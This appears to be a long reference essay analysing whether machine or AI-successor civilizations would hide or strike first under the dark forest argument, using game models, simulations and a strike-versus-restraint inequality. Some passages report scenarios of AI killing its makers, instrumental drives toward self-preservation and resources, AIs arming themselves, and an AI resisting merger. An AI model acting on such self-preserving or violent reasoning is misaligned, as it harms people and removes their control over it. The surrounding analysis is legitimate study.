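# Would machine civilizations hide or strike first? The dark forest argument applied to post-biological and AI-successor civilizations

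## The dark forest argument and the machine traits that might change it

The dark forest argument holds that a civilization which cannot know its neighbours' intentions should stay hidden and destroy any neighbour it finds. The name comes from *The Dark Forest*, a 2008 novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin. Most people who discuss the argument treat it as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations when the galaxy has a huge number of planets and life has had billions of years to spread. Liu's answer is that other civilizations exist but stay silent, because those that revealed themselves were destroyed. Greg Bear's 1987 novel *The Forge of God* had already expressed a similar idea, comparing humanity to an infant crying in a wood with wolves in it.

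Liu's reasoning covers civilizations of any kind, though readers tend to picture evolved creatures. Several astronomers expect most old civilizations to be machines. A machine intelligence might plan over millions of years, keep the same goals throughout, copy itself, and weigh risks differently from any animal. Any of these traits could make Liu's advice better or worse, and could affect the case for hiding differently from the case for striking.

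### The parts of the argument

In the prologue of *The Dark Forest* (Liu, 2015), the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie gives a younger scholar two axioms for a new science of "cosmic sociology". The first is that survival is a civilization's primary need, and the second is that "Civilization continuously grows and expands, but the total matter in the universe remains constant." Ye adds that the science also needs two concepts, chains of suspicion and the technological explosion, but leaves without explaining either.

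Zhang (2024), in *The 'Three-Body Problem', the Imperative of Survival*, explains the first concept. Civilization A cannot tell whether B is benevolent or malicious. A also cannot tell whether B thinks A is benevolent, or whether B thinks that A thinks B is, and so on. Friendly messages do not help, since a hostile civilization would send the same ones.

The technological explosion is the possibility that a weak civilization becomes a strong one in a very short time. Discover's *China's 'Dark Forest' Answer to 'Star Wars' Optimism* likens such a neighbour to a ticking time bomb. Distance adds to the danger. A civilization looking at a neighbour 100 light years away sees it as it was a century ago, and a strike launched at once needs at least another century to arrive, so the neighbour has at least two hundred years to advance beyond what the attacker saw.

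The two axioms alone do not lead to Liu's conclusion. In *Dark Forest Theory*, the blogger changkun rebuilt the argument as a game and checked the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Two civilizations that both put survival first and face finite resources can still live in peace if they have verifiable intentions, enforceable treaties, defences that make a first strike hopeless, or contact quick enough for each side to punish the other's bad behaviour. To reach Liu's conclusion, changkun has to rule out all of these. The axiom about finite matter never enters the formal model, and supports the argument only informally, because competition for resources plausibly makes a neighbour more likely to turn dangerous.

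The chain of suspicion is also a weaker argument than the novel suggests. As changkun shows, it turns even a very small chance of a real threat into a certainty of attack only by assuming that some peaceful civilizations would strike at almost no provocation. That assumption is hidden in a sum that starts with the chance that the neighbour is a real threat, then adds the chance that it strikes out of fear, the chance that it fears your fear, and so on.

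Suppose instead that civilizations are alike, and that a failed strike reveals the attacker and draws a return strike just as likely to kill. A civilization that waits dies if the other side strikes successfully, while one that attacks dies if its strike fails and the reply succeeds. If strikes take almost no resources, attacking is safer only when the other side is more likely to strike than one's own strike is to fail. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the other side is hostile and will strike regardless. If strikes succeed 70 percent of the time, a peaceful civilization would attack only if it put the chance of being attacked above 30 percent, so no peaceful civilization attacks, and they have no reason to fear each other. If strikes succeed 95 percent of the time, the threshold falls to 5 percent and everyone strikes. This is a Hobbesian trap, in which two parties that would both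 prefer peace attack because each fears the other will attack first.

### Hiding is one piece of advice and striking is another

Liu's hunter hides, and he shoots whatever he finds. From here on, a dark forest strategy means doing either or both. The arguments for hiding and for shooting are quite different.

In changkun's model, hiding makes sense if some hostile civilizations exist, staying quiet lowers the chance of being found, and extinction is a very large loss. A first strike, meaning an attack on a civilization that has not attacked, requires stronger conditions. Once two civilizations have found each other, mutual restraint and mutual attack can both be stable, though restraint is better for both. The safer choice depends on how often strikes succeed. Suppose that a tenth of civilizations always strike and each of the rest has a 50 percent chance of striking. The other side then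 strikes 55 percent of the time, so if strikes take almost no resources, attacking is safer once strikes succeed more than 45 percent of the time.

Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a harsher conclusion with a simpler game. An alien civilization hears from Earth and either strikes or does nothing. If it does nothing, Earth gets the chance to strike. Whoever strikes destroys the other and gains from it, so the alien civilization strikes. Naudé compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. But the game's payoffs guarantee that the alien civilization strikes, because strikes always succeed, use no resources and attract no third party's attention. Naudé warns in the text that a strike may reveal the attacker's position, but doesn't include that risk in the game.

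Simulations by changkun show how much such details matter. In one, a hundred civilizations passed on their habits to successors, a tenth of them were hostile, and strikes succeeded 70 percent of the time. Broadcasting fell from 70 percent of civilizations to at most 5 percent in all twelve runs. Striking also fell, to at most 2 percent, even though the strike success rate was well above the 45 percent threshold. This happened because detection was rarely mutual, so strikers mostly killed civilizations that had not noticed them, and exposed themselves in the process.

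A second simulation let civilizations grow at different speeds and reason about each case. The non-hostile ones struck 68 percent of the neighbours they found that were at least five times smaller, 1 percent of their peers, and none that were larger. When changkun raised the attacker's loss from a strike from 0.05 percent to 5 percent of the loss from extinction, first strikes nearly stopped. These simulations are simplified models with settings changkun chose, and they are not evidence about the real universe. They do suggest that striking first, as the novel's hunter does, depends on unequal strength and on the attacker losing little by it.

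Strategists distinguish a pre-emptive strike, made because an attack is believed to be on its way, from a preventive strike, made against a neighbour that is harmless today but could become a rival later. The technological explosion is an argument for prevention. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with Aliens?*, knew of no earlier work on a preventive first strike meant to eliminate competitors. Korhonen drew on the Cold War, when two antagonists could destroy each other and each had some rationale for a disarming first strike, and concluded that even irrationally aggressive civilizations can probably be deterred.

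The risks behind the two motives can be combined. If a neighbour has a 2 percent chance of being hostile now, and otherwise an 8 percent chance of becoming a lethal threat before anyone can check, the total risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.92, or a little under 10 percent. Most of that risk comes from what the neighbour might become, and it assumes, as changkun admits, that a civilization which becomes able to destroy its neighbour also becomes willing to. Nothing the neighbour does today can disprove that fear, whereas preparations for an attack would at least leave evidence to look for.

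### The strike comparison and the hiding test

It helps to have one sum into which all of this can go. The strike comparison below is this reference's own bookkeeping, and none of the authors above uses it in this form. It measures every gain and loss as a share of the deciding civilization's future, so that 1 means losing everything and 0.01 means losing a hundredth. Striking pays when

*h* > (1 − *s*)*r* + *x* + *c* + *g*

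The left side, *h*, is the loss the civilization expects if it leaves the neighbour alone. On the right, *s* is the chance that the strike leaves nobody able to hit back, and *r* is the loss if survivors do retaliate (a second strike, in nuclear strategy), so (1 − *s*)*r* is the expected loss from retaliation. The term *x* is the expected loss from responses by civilizations that the striker has not detected but that may see the strike. The term *c* is the loss from carrying out the strike itself, and *g* is the benefit that a living neighbour would have brought through trade, knowledge or help.

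For illustration, suppose *h* is 0.10, *s* 0.9, *r* 0.5, *x* 0.02, *c* 0.001 and *g* zero. Retaliation then contributes 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the right side comes to 0.071, which is less than 0.10, so the civilization should strike. If *s* is instead 0.5, retaliation contributes 0.25 and the right side rises to 0.271, which makes striking a bad mistake. The answer changes when *s* is about 0.84. It would also change, with *s* at 0.9, if *x* rose from 0.02 to 0.05, a small change in a quantity that nobody knows how to estimate. Dam (2026) proves a related limit in *First Attack, Final Offensive*: unless every alternative is known to be fatal, any case for striking that assumes nothing about unobserved parties fails if there is an even chance that one of them acts.

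The sum is crude in three ways. It includes in *r* everything that survivors might do, even attacks they would have made anyway. It treats *h* as fixed, but a neighbour that expects a strike is more likely to launch one, so *h* depends partly on what the neighbour believes about the civilization doing the sum. It also treats a one-in-ten chance of losing everything as equal to the certain loss of a tenth, which not every agent would accept.

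Hiding has a matching test. Concealment means giving up output, speed or growth in order to be harder to detect, and it pays when

output given up < fall in the chance of being found × loss if found

Suppose a civilization can cut its chance of being found from 30 to 20 percent by giving up 1 percent of its future output. It should do so if it would lose more than a tenth of its future by being found. The condition that changkun derives for hiding has the same form, with two refinements. The output given up should include the benefits of contact that a silent civilization misses, and the loss from being found should include only the loss beyond what an undetected civilization would risk anyway.

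In this test, the threat of a strike matters because it raises the loss from being found. If nobody strikes, that loss shrinks toward zero and hiding is a waste. In the first of changkun's simulations, most civilizations kept broadcasting when the hostile ones were removed and there was enough to gain from contact.

### Why the neighbours might be machines

In a post-biological civilization, machines, including uploaded minds, do most of the thinking and make most of the decisions. The usual argument for expecting such civilizations is that many stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so any other civilization has probably had technology for far longer than Earth has. Culture and technology also change much faster than bodies evolve. The astronomer Martin Rees argued in The Conversation that machines could keep improving themselves for billions of years, so an outside observer would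 be unlikely to catch the brief period of human-level organic intelligence. He later suggested in Scientific American that such machines could last a billion years. Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute, which searches for signals from other civilizations, made a similar case at an astrobiology conference in Chicago, according to Smithsonian magazine's *SETI and the Rise of the Machines*.

This rests on an argument about sampling. Suppose the biological phase of a technological civilization lasts 10,000 years and the machine phase a billion. Even if only one civilization in a hundred makes the transition, machine civilizations will together exist for a thousand times as many years as biological ones, so a civilization met at a random moment will almost certainly be a machine one. The conclusion holds only if the transition is reasonably common and the machines last, and we don't know whether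 either is true.

De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, examined the idea using the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy. The equation multiplies the rate at which stars form by several fractions (stars with planets, habitable planets, planets with life, with intelligence, with detectable technology) and by the average lifetime of a civilization. Because guesses at these factors differ by many orders of magnitude, De Visscher drew each one at random from a wide range, 100,000 times per run, and looked at the spread of results.

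Each run used two linked versions of the equation, one for biological civilizations and one for artificial ones. Building an AI was treated as an extra step, with the same odds as developing interstellar communication. If one civilization in a hundred develops interstellar communication, one in ten thousand also builds an AI. But De Visscher usually gave the artificial civilizations longer lifetimes. The table shows how often each kind of intelligence was "dominant" under three assumptions about median lifetimes.

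| Median lifetime, biological / artificial | Milky Way: biological | Milky Way: artificial | Milky Way: neither | Observable universe: artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years / 1 million years | 15.7% | 48.2% | 36.1% | 99.52% |
| 1 million years / 1 million years | 29.1% | 48.0% | 22.9% | 99.52% |
| 1,000 years / 100 million years | 3.4% | 75.0% | 21.6% | 99.97% |

Machines come out ahead in every scenario, in large part because of a counting rule. De Visscher counts any space that contains an artificial intelligence as dominated by it, however many biological civilizations are also there. In the second scenario, biological civilizations are about a hundred times more numerous, yet machines dominate 48 percent of galaxies and biological civilizations 29 percent. De Visscher defends the rule by arguing that machines would spread orders of magnitude faster, making long jumps and then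 filling in locally. This is plausible, but it comes close to assuming that machines will dominate.

When De Visscher made life so improbable that about 95 percent of simulated galaxies were empty, artificial intelligence still appeared more often than biological intelligence, in 3.5 percent of runs compared with 1.5 percent. The simulations therefore support the conditional claim that if machines outlast their makers or spread further, a neighbour is more likely to be a machine. Whether there is any neighbour in the Milky Way remains open, since between about 22 and 36 percent of the runs in the table had none, depending on the scenario.

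Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, disputes that machines would last. Garrett proposes that superintelligence, an intelligence far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, arrives before a civilization has settled other planets and ends it within 100 to 200 years. On an optimistic version of the Drake equation, that leaves one or two communicating civilizations in the galaxy at any time. The galaxy would be empty of machines too only if the AI perished along with its makers, which Garrett suggests could happen in a nuclear war that runs out of control once AI makes the military decisions. But in another of Garrett's scenarios, the superintelligence kills its makers with an engineered virus. That would leave an AI-successor civilization, one run by AI systems that replaced or inherited from the species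 that built them.

### Four traits

Four traits might set such a civilization apart from evolved creatures, and each bears on particular terms of the strike comparison.

The first trait is a long time horizon. An agent's discount rate is how much less weight it gives an outcome for each year of delay. At 1 percent a year, a disaster a thousand years away counts for about a twenty-thousandth of the same disaster today, so the agent has very little reason to strike a rival that won't be a threat until then. At a rate near zero, the disaster counts almost in full, which raises *h*. But the late consequences of striking also count for more: retaliation by survivors, the response of unobserved parties, and the loss of everything a living neighbour might have offered.

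A civilization has value stability if its goals stay the same over time and across its copies. The opposite is value drift. A peaceful neighbour whose goals cannot drift will not turn hostile later, which reduces *h*, but only for an observer who can know that the neighbour's goals are both peaceful and fixed.

Self-copying affects *s*. A civilization that has copied itself to many stars is very hard to destroy completely, so an attacker has to expect retaliation. But the same ability lets a small neighbour become a large one quickly, which is the danger of a technological explosion.

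Whether the comparison is the right calculation depends on a civilization's attitude to risk. Some agents would give up a great deal to avoid a small chance of extinction, while others would gamble for a larger share of the universe, so two civilizations facing the same numbers could choose differently.

All of this assumes that a machine civilization still wants to survive and still needs what its neighbours have. De Visscher, for one, expects that two artificial intelligences would merge if they met.

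## Whether machine civilizations would still compete for survival and resources

Liu's two axioms fit evolved creatures well, because lineages that did not struggle to survive, or did not spread when they could, mostly died out. Machines originate differently and might want different things. If they have no use for what their neighbours own, a neighbour is less likely to turn dangerous. This lowers *h*, the loss a civilization expects from leaving its neighbour alone, and weakens the case for both striking first and hiding.

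Much of the writing on the Fermi paradox assumes that machines would spread. In 1975 the astronomer Michael Hart pointed out that probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cover the galaxy in as little as 650,000 years, as Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) recounts. The cosmologist Frank Tipler argued in 1980 that self-replicating machines of roughly human intelligence could cover it in under 300 million years with the rockets available at the time, according to Williams (2023), in *Why don't we see robotic civilizations rapidly expanding across the universe?* Hart and Tipler both concluded that nobody else is out there. Several later writers think machines may be out there but have no wish to expand.

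### Motives that might not outlast biology

Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, describes two models of an advanced civilization. The "empire-state" spreads from star to star, using the resources of an ever larger volume of space and adding inhabitants without limit. The "city-state" stays in or near its home system and tries to do more with the resources it has, above all more computation. It stays compact partly because distance delays communication. Light takes about four hours to get from the Sun to Neptune and more than four years to reach the nearest star, so the halves of a mind spread over two stars would need years to exchange messages.

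Ćirković thinks the city-state is the likelier outcome, and accuses futurists of inconsistency because they explain human conquest and colonization by natural selection, then expect the same behaviour from beings that natural selection no longer shapes. Filling every available niche is a result of one kind of evolution, and intelligence doesn't require it. Uploaded minds would have no genes to pass on and no kin to favour, and could easily copy themselves whenever they liked. A dying star wouldn't force them to leave either, because fusion turns less than 1 percent of a star's mass into usable energy, and the gravitational field of the remnant holds at least ten times as much.

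Conquest also takes a lot of resources, especially when the target's inhabitants fight back. An arms race uses up resources a civilization wanted for something else, and Ćirković adds that a large conquering force is a constant temptation to tyranny at home.

Ćirković expects a city-state to still monitor the galaxy with tiny probes, much as Greek cities kept scouts and agents abroad. It would also be hard to see, since light and radio that leak into space are wasted energy. Concealment normally means giving up output, but a city-state would get some of it as a by-product of efficiency.

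Ćirković defines advanced civilizations as immune to almost every threat to their existence, with no environment dangerous enough to put selection pressure on them. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use his argument against Liu, because a civilization that no neighbour can hurt has no reason to strike first, whether biological or machine. Ćirković gives good reasons to doubt that machines would build empires, but he assumes they don't face the danger on which the dark forest argument depends.

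Efficient city-states could still come into conflict. Ćirković mentions a suggestion that they might "contain" would-be empire builders among their neighbours, which they could hardly do without some means of force. City-states might also fetch materials from nearby systems instead of settling there, and a neighbour might want the same materials.

Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio argue in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* that posthuman evolution will not involve natural selection, which favoured survival of the fittest. They conclude that it "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all", and that the machines might lead quiet, contemplative lives. But this shows only that peaceful machines are possible. The article also predicts that humans will be unable to fathom such beings' motives or intentions, and Liu's hunter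 fears neighbours whose intentions he cannot know.

In a May 2026 article, the astrophysicist Sergey Popov argues that as civilizations become too complex for their makers to manage, they will hand more of their strategic decisions to AI. A rational AI, in his view, would see little point in spreading across the galaxy if the main motives were prestige and romance. Ivliev (2026) summarizes and replies to the article in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. Ivliev accepts the point about prestige but notes that what is rational depends on the goal, so an AI that doesn't care about prestige or romance may still have other reasons to expand.

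### Cooperation, merger and having enough

Rees and Livio expect peace because natural selection will stop, whereas Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, expects it because selection will continue. On this view, morality is a set of adaptations to problems of cooperation, and AIs that meet the conditions for evolution would face the same pressure to cooperate as living things do. Cooperation also becomes more useful as a society grows safer and richer. Vallstrom also argues that each additional star is worth less than the one before, so at some point there is no incentive to colonize the rest of the galaxy.

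Williams, reporting on an earlier version of the preprint, gives some of the supporting points. A population spread over a surface can't keep growing exponentially, because newcomers have to travel further and further to find room. Very fast reproduction can be a disadvantage when numbers outrun resources. Human births peaked in 2012, and forecasters expect them to keep falling.

Cooperation usually evolves among parties that meet repeatedly and can reward or punish each other. AIs sharing a solar system could fit that description, but neighbouring civilizations 100 light years apart fit it poorly, because one question and its answer take 200 years.

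The other difficulty is that returns diminish faster for some purposes than for others. A second star may add little to a civilization's comfort but greatly extend its lifespan. According to Williams, Vallstrom speculates that very advanced AIs might gather clusters of galaxies together and influence star formation to prepare for the heat death of the universe, the far-off state in which no usable energy remains. Such an AI could find a use for every star it can reach, including its neighbours'.

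In De Visscher's scenario, AIs merge instead of trading and collaborating as they do in Vallstrom's. It begins with an AI that humans send out to find and prepare habitable planets, with the goal of maximizing humanity's chance of survival. The AI would soon also seek to preserve itself so that it could help protect humanity, and to become more intelligent so that it could better preserve itself. De Visscher expects such an AI to ignore or study an unrelated biological civilization, because it would regard that civilization as neither a threat nor a resource. Two AIs that met would each try to absorb the other's intelligence and would merge in the process, forming a network with no rogue members.

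De Visscher also suggests that an AI might deliberately leave a biological civilization alone, in case that civilization one day builds an AI with useful new algorithms. In the strike comparison, this possibility gives a positive value to *g*, the benefit a living neighbour would have brought.

The merger is the weak point in this argument. De Visscher asserts that merging would have far greater advantages than any other strategy, but doesn't say what would happen to the two AIs' goals. If one exists to protect humans and the other to protect a different species, the merged AI must either serve both or abandon one of them. An AI that expected the merger to set back its own goal would have a reason to resist, and perhaps to attack before the other could absorb it. De Visscher also calls biological life no threat yet expects it to build its own AIs, which is odd because such a sudden leap is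 what Liu means by a technological explosion.

### Survival and resources as means to other ends

A machine may try to survive even if it didn't inherit a will to live. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both argued that an agent with almost any goal has reason to survive and gather resources, because both make it more likely to achieve that goal. A machine whose only goal is to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and none if it is destroyed. The idea that agents with very different final goals converge on the same intermediate ones is called instrumental convergence. De Visscher's AI, which starts out caring only about humans and ends up protecting itself, is a small example.

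This is a serious problem for the view that competition will fade along with biology. Ćirković, Popov, and Rees and Livio all argue that certain motives came from our ancestors and need not survive them, but instrumental convergence doesn't depend on ancestry. How strongly it applies does depend on the goal. An AI that wants to keep one archive intact or finish one calculation might need no more than a single star. "Almost any goal" should therefore be read as almost any goal that more time and matter would always serve better.

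This conclusion is also much weaker than Liu's. The drive to survive might make a machine dangerous to its neighbours, but it should also make the machine careful about attacking them, because a first strike can get the attacker killed, either by survivors or by a witness it had not detected.

Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger described military strength as a convergent goal too. A self-improving AI has to deal with rivals, such as governments or other AIs that might stop it. Weapons would help it fight them, and would improve its bargaining position even if it never used them, so even an AI with benevolent goals might arm itself. How heavily it armed itself would depend on how many rivals it had and how quickly it outgrew them. An AI that easily gained control of its home planet might have little reason to arm until it suspected that it had neighbours. Even if it then armed purely for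 defence, its arsenal would look to outsiders much like one built for attack.

In Ivliev's gentler version, a civilization expands to create backups, because one confined to a single star system could lose everything in one catastrophe. Sending copies of its knowledge elsewhere would take few resources once machines do the work. Ivliev imagines a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy would be about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, which a square kilometre of solar collector near Earth would receive in about nine hours. Sending one probe to each of the 10,000 or so star systems within 100 light years, over 10,000 years, would mean one launch a year. Averaged over the year, each probe's kinetic energy comes to about 1.4 megawatts, less than a large wind turbine can produce.

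Ivliev's condition for such a programme is *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would end an unprotected civilization, *V* is the value the civilization puts on its long-term survival, and *c* is the resources the programme takes. Because *c* is so small, almost any concern for the future is enough to meet the condition.

But the formula leaves out neighbouring civilizations. If *V*, the civilization's whole future, is set at 1, and backups remove a 1 percent risk for a ten-thousandth of its resources, they are well worth making. They are no longer worthwhile if the probes also add 2 percentage points to the chance that someone hostile finds and destroys the civilization. Ivliev expects the probes to be few, small and mostly dormant, partly to make them harder to detect. Such expansion would fit a galaxy in which civilizations worry about being noticed,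 and it need not threaten anyone. But a neighbour that discovered a probe couldn't easily tell whether it was there to store a backup or to scout.

### Naudé's two games

Naudé goes furthest in applying the dark forest argument to machines. If AI on Earth is heading towards superintelligence, and Earth is typical, then any advanced civilization we encounter will probably be run by an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Naudé follows Liu's reasoning and concludes that it would strike. He tries to show this with two small games based on earlier work by Yasser.

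In the first, Earth decides whether to broadcast, unaware of a civilization near the star Proxima Centauri. In the tables below, *L* is the loss from being destroyed and *G* is the gain from destroying the other side. Both are positive.

| Earth's move | Alien civilization's move | Earth gets | Aliens get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | Reply | 0 | 0 |
| Broadcast | Stay silent | 0 | 0 |
| Broadcast | Strike | −*L* | *G* |
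| Stay silent | Broadcast or stay silent | 0 | 0 |

One solves such a game by starting from the last move. Once Earth has broadcast, the aliens get *G* if they strike and 0 from either of their other options, so they strike. Earth can foresee this, so it stays silent.

The second game begins after the aliens have heard from Earth.

| Alien civilization's move | Earth's move | Earth gets | Aliens get |
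|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | None | −*L* | *G* |
| Do nothing | Strike | *G* | −*L* |
| Do nothing | Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

This is the game from the first section, in which the aliens strike because Earth would otherwise strike them. They would strike even if they were sure Earth was harmless, because *G* is also better than 0.

The results of both games follow from *G* being positive. Naudé describes *G* as the value of averting a possible hostile action by Earth in the future. Yet in the first game Earth has no move that could harm the aliens, so their payoff includes a reward for removing a danger that doesn't exist. In the second game Earth can attack, but its only motive is its own *G*, the value of removing the danger from the aliens. Each side is dangerous because the other is, and this mutual fear is built into the payoffs from the start.

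The result also assumes that strikes take no effort, always succeed and draw no response, and that peaceful contact has no value. Suppose a striker gets *G* minus *k*, where *k* is the combined loss from retaliation, the response of unobserved parties and the effort of the attack. If *k* is larger than *G*, the aliens in the first game don't strike, and Earth should broadcast if it would gain anything from a reply. In the second game, Earth no longer wants to strike at its last move, so the aliens have no attack to fear and no reason to strike either.

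None of these payoffs depends on the player being a machine, and they would be identical for a biological civilization with a reliable weapon. The AGI appears only in the surrounding argument, where Naudé supposes that it has a head start of perhaps millions of years and could easily destroy others from a distance. It might, for instance, broadcast malicious code that its victims download and run.

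That would help to justify the assumption that strikes are reliable and use few resources. But it is hard to reconcile with the second game, in which Earth can destroy the aliens as easily as they can destroy it. A machine so far ahead has little to fear from Earth as it is now, so *G* would have to come almost entirely from what Earth might become.

Naudé admits that the argument may reflect human bias, but goes on to draw policy advice from it. Naudé cites Gale and colleagues, who suggest that superintelligences might not see each other as threats or resources, and might prefer to collaborate or keep apart. In terms of the games, Gale and colleagues doubt that *G* is positive.

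### Whether selection still acts on machines

In *Too Damned Quiet?*, Kent (2011) argues that evolution may work on the scale of whole civilizations. If life is fairly common, species from different planets meet from time to time, and these meetings often leave one side extinct or permanently quieter, then after long enough most of the survivors will be hard to notice. This doesn't require planning, because although some species may hide out of caution, others may just happen never to broadcast or leave home, and live longer as a result.

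Kent's mechanism can operate even if Rees and Livio are right that natural selection will stop among machines. Selection in the usual sense needs variation, inheritance and unequal success. A machine civilization might prevent it at home by making exact copies of its programs and checking them. That is harder between colonies, because a correction sent to a colony 100 light years away takes a century to arrive, and the colony may have changed by then. (The section on self-copying covers how copying errors build up among self-replicating probes.) Selection between separate civilizations, though, doesn't require inheritance. If somebody destroys the conspicuous ones, the inconspicuous ones are left, whatever they are made of and however they reproduce.

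It is less clear whether this process also favours aggression. Kent acknowledges a problem with his first account of how it might. A predator that takes over a conspicuous planet becomes conspicuous itself. Even if the attack is perfectly stealthy, observers can infer from the sudden silence that someone may have moved in. The predator could make it look as though the victims had destroyed themselves, but observers would stop believing this after several neighbours disappeared in the same way.

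However, if fear of exposure stops every predator from attacking, species that broadcast are no longer selected against. Kent's solution is a mixed population in which some species attack whatever they can see, others watch for attackers and may prey on them, and the rest stay quiet. In changkun's simulation with inherited habits, broadcasting and striking both became rare because selection acted against all conspicuous behaviour, including attacks.

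Kent answers the objection that advanced aliens would be too civilized to fight by arguing that everything alive has presumably evolved to compete for resources, so any species that controls a lot of them has probably kept a strong urge to live and multiply. This part of the argument applies least well to machines, though instrumental convergence could give them another reason to compete.

Kent's reply to the objection that Earth has nothing an advanced civilization could want also applies to machine civilizations. He argues that great empires have taken small, unpromising territories because doing so took so little effort, and he imagines three bored alien undergraduates conquering Earth as a holiday project with borrowed lab equipment. Machines that can copy themselves easily might need even less effort.

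Selection has a more straightforward effect on numbers. Imagine a thousand machine civilizations, of which 999 stay at home. The other founds colonies, and its settlements double in number every 10,000 years. After 200,000 years it has about a million, so nearly every inhabited system in the region belongs to the one civilization that wanted to spread. Vallstrom's point about crowding means the doubling can't go on forever, but it only has to last a short time by galactic standards. Ivliev makes the same objection to any theory in which all machines stay at home, since a single exception could seed a large region within a few million years.

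Observations put some limit on how common expanding civilizations can be. Ćirković cites an estimate that the median age of the galaxy's Earth-like planets is 1.8 billion years greater than Earth's, which gives an early expander time to cross the galaxy thousands of times. Astronomers have found no sign of one here, and an infrared survey that Ivliev cites found no obvious case of a civilization using most of another galaxy's starlight. If a thousand civilizations had arisen early enough to reach us, and each had even a 0.3 percent chance of expanding visibly, there would be only about a 5 percent chance of seeing none. So either there have been few civilizations, or they very rarely expand visibly. Civilizations that expand quietly could be more common. So could aggressive ones that stay at home, because a civilization may be willing to attack occupied planets without wanting to settle empty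 ones.

### How many aggressors would be enough

Peaceful civilizations might have to act defensively even if aggressors are rare. Naudé quotes Miller and Felton's argument that a peaceful species should realize evolution could easily have produced an imperialistic or xenocidal one elsewhere, and might sensibly colonize its neighbourhood in self-defence. But other civilizations may not know that the colonizing is defensive. Baum and colleagues, whom Naudé also cites, warn that a civilization that appears to be expanding rapidly could provoke a pre-emptive attack.

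Striking and hiding have very different thresholds for how rare aggression must be before it can be ignored. Suppose that an aggressive neighbour would certainly destroy you and a peaceful one never would. Then *h* is the chance that your neighbour is aggressive. With the first section's illustrative values, if strikes leave no survivors nine times in ten, a first strike is worthwhile only when *h* is above about 7 percent. If they leave no survivors half the time, *h* must be above 27 percent. If one civilization in a hundred is aggressive, striking a neighbour you know nothing else about is a mistake in both cases.

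Whether hiding is worthwhile depends on how many civilizations might be listening. In the first section's example, hiding was worthwhile if the expected loss from being found was more than a tenth of the civilization's future. If the share of aggressors stays at one in a hundred and only one civilization is in range, the expected loss is 1 percent, so hiding isn't worthwhile. With eleven in range, the chance that at least one is aggressive is just over 10 percent, so hiding is worthwhile. With a hundred in range, that chance is 63 percent.

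Those hundred listeners are also a reason not to strike, if they could see the attack and trace it to its source. A few aggressors among many civilizations therefore strengthen the case for staying quiet and against a visible first strike.

Rare aggressors could still set off attacks by everyone else in two ways. One is the Hobbesian trap. In changkun's simplest model, where nobody else is watching, fewer aggressors are needed to trigger the trap when strikes are more reliable. If strikes fail one time in a hundred, everyone attacks once slightly more than one civilization in a hundred is an aggressor. If they fail one time in a thousand, the threshold falls to slightly more than one in a thousand.

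Kent also worries about noisy neighbours. A peaceful, weak and loud civilization can draw predators to the region, and a quiet one nearby might destroy it for that reason alone. Kent thinks this is arguably less dangerous than leaving the neighbour in place, since it will probably only get louder. Even perfect proof of goodwill would not protect the neighbour, because the motive for attacking does not depend on its intentions. However, the attack makes sense only if it is less likely to attract a predator than the noise it stops, and if predators have not already started looking.

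## How a long time horizon changes the case for striking first

A machine that can replace its own parts doesn't have to plan for old age, and its makers could give it a discount rate near zero. They could also design it to care about nothing after a set deadline, so a machine need not be patient. But an impatient machine is no harder to understand than an impatient animal, so this section examines a civilization that cares about the next million years almost as much as the next century.

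Such patience enlarges both sides of the strike comparison, and the balance between them depends on how long each danger lasts.

### Slow threats and slow revenge

Suppose a neighbour has a chance λ of destroying the civilization in any given year, and that this chance never changes. If the civilization discounts the future at a yearly rate δ, the loss it expects from leaving the neighbour alone is

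*h* = λ / (δ + λ)

Discounting and danger both reduce the value of later years, and *h* is the part of the reduction that comes from danger. The second column of the table gives *h* for a neighbour with a one-in-a-million chance of attacking fatally each year, and the third gives *h* for a neighbour with twice that chance.

| Yearly discount rate | Loss at a danger of 1 in a million | Loss at a danger of 2 in a million |
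|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 17% |
| 1 in a million | 50% | 67% |

With the first section's illustrative values, a strike is worthwhile when *h* is above about 7 percent. A civilization that discounts the future at 1 percent a year would ignore this neighbour, while one that discounts at one in a million a year would attack an identical neighbour. The decision switches at a discount rate of about 13 in a million a year.

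However, this argument holds the losses from striking fixed while the loss from waiting grows. An enemy provoked by the strike may also stay dangerous for a very long time. Suppose the strike is certain to destroy the neighbour but also certain to reveal the attacker to an undetected civilization that is twice as dangerous. Then *x*, the loss from unobserved parties, is the figure in the third column, which is larger than the figure in the second at every discount rate. When a strike replaces one lasting danger with another, a lower discount rate increases the loss from both, and the civilization should prefer the smaller danger.

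The result is less comforting if the strike might create an enemy but is not certain to. For a civilization with a discount rate of zero, any permanent danger is eventually fatal, so *h* is 1. Suppose a strike has a 50 percent chance of leaving survivors who will hunt the attacker forever, and a 30 percent chance of attracting some other permanent enemy. The expected losses from striking add up to about 0.8, which is still better than certain destruction. A strike with even odds of leaving survivors was a bad mistake in the first section, but here it is worth making because it offers some chance of having no enemies.

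This argument depends on the neighbour being the only danger. If other causes, such as accidents or other civilizations, have a yearly chance ρ of destroying the civilization, they act like extra discounting:

*h* = λ / (δ + ρ + λ)

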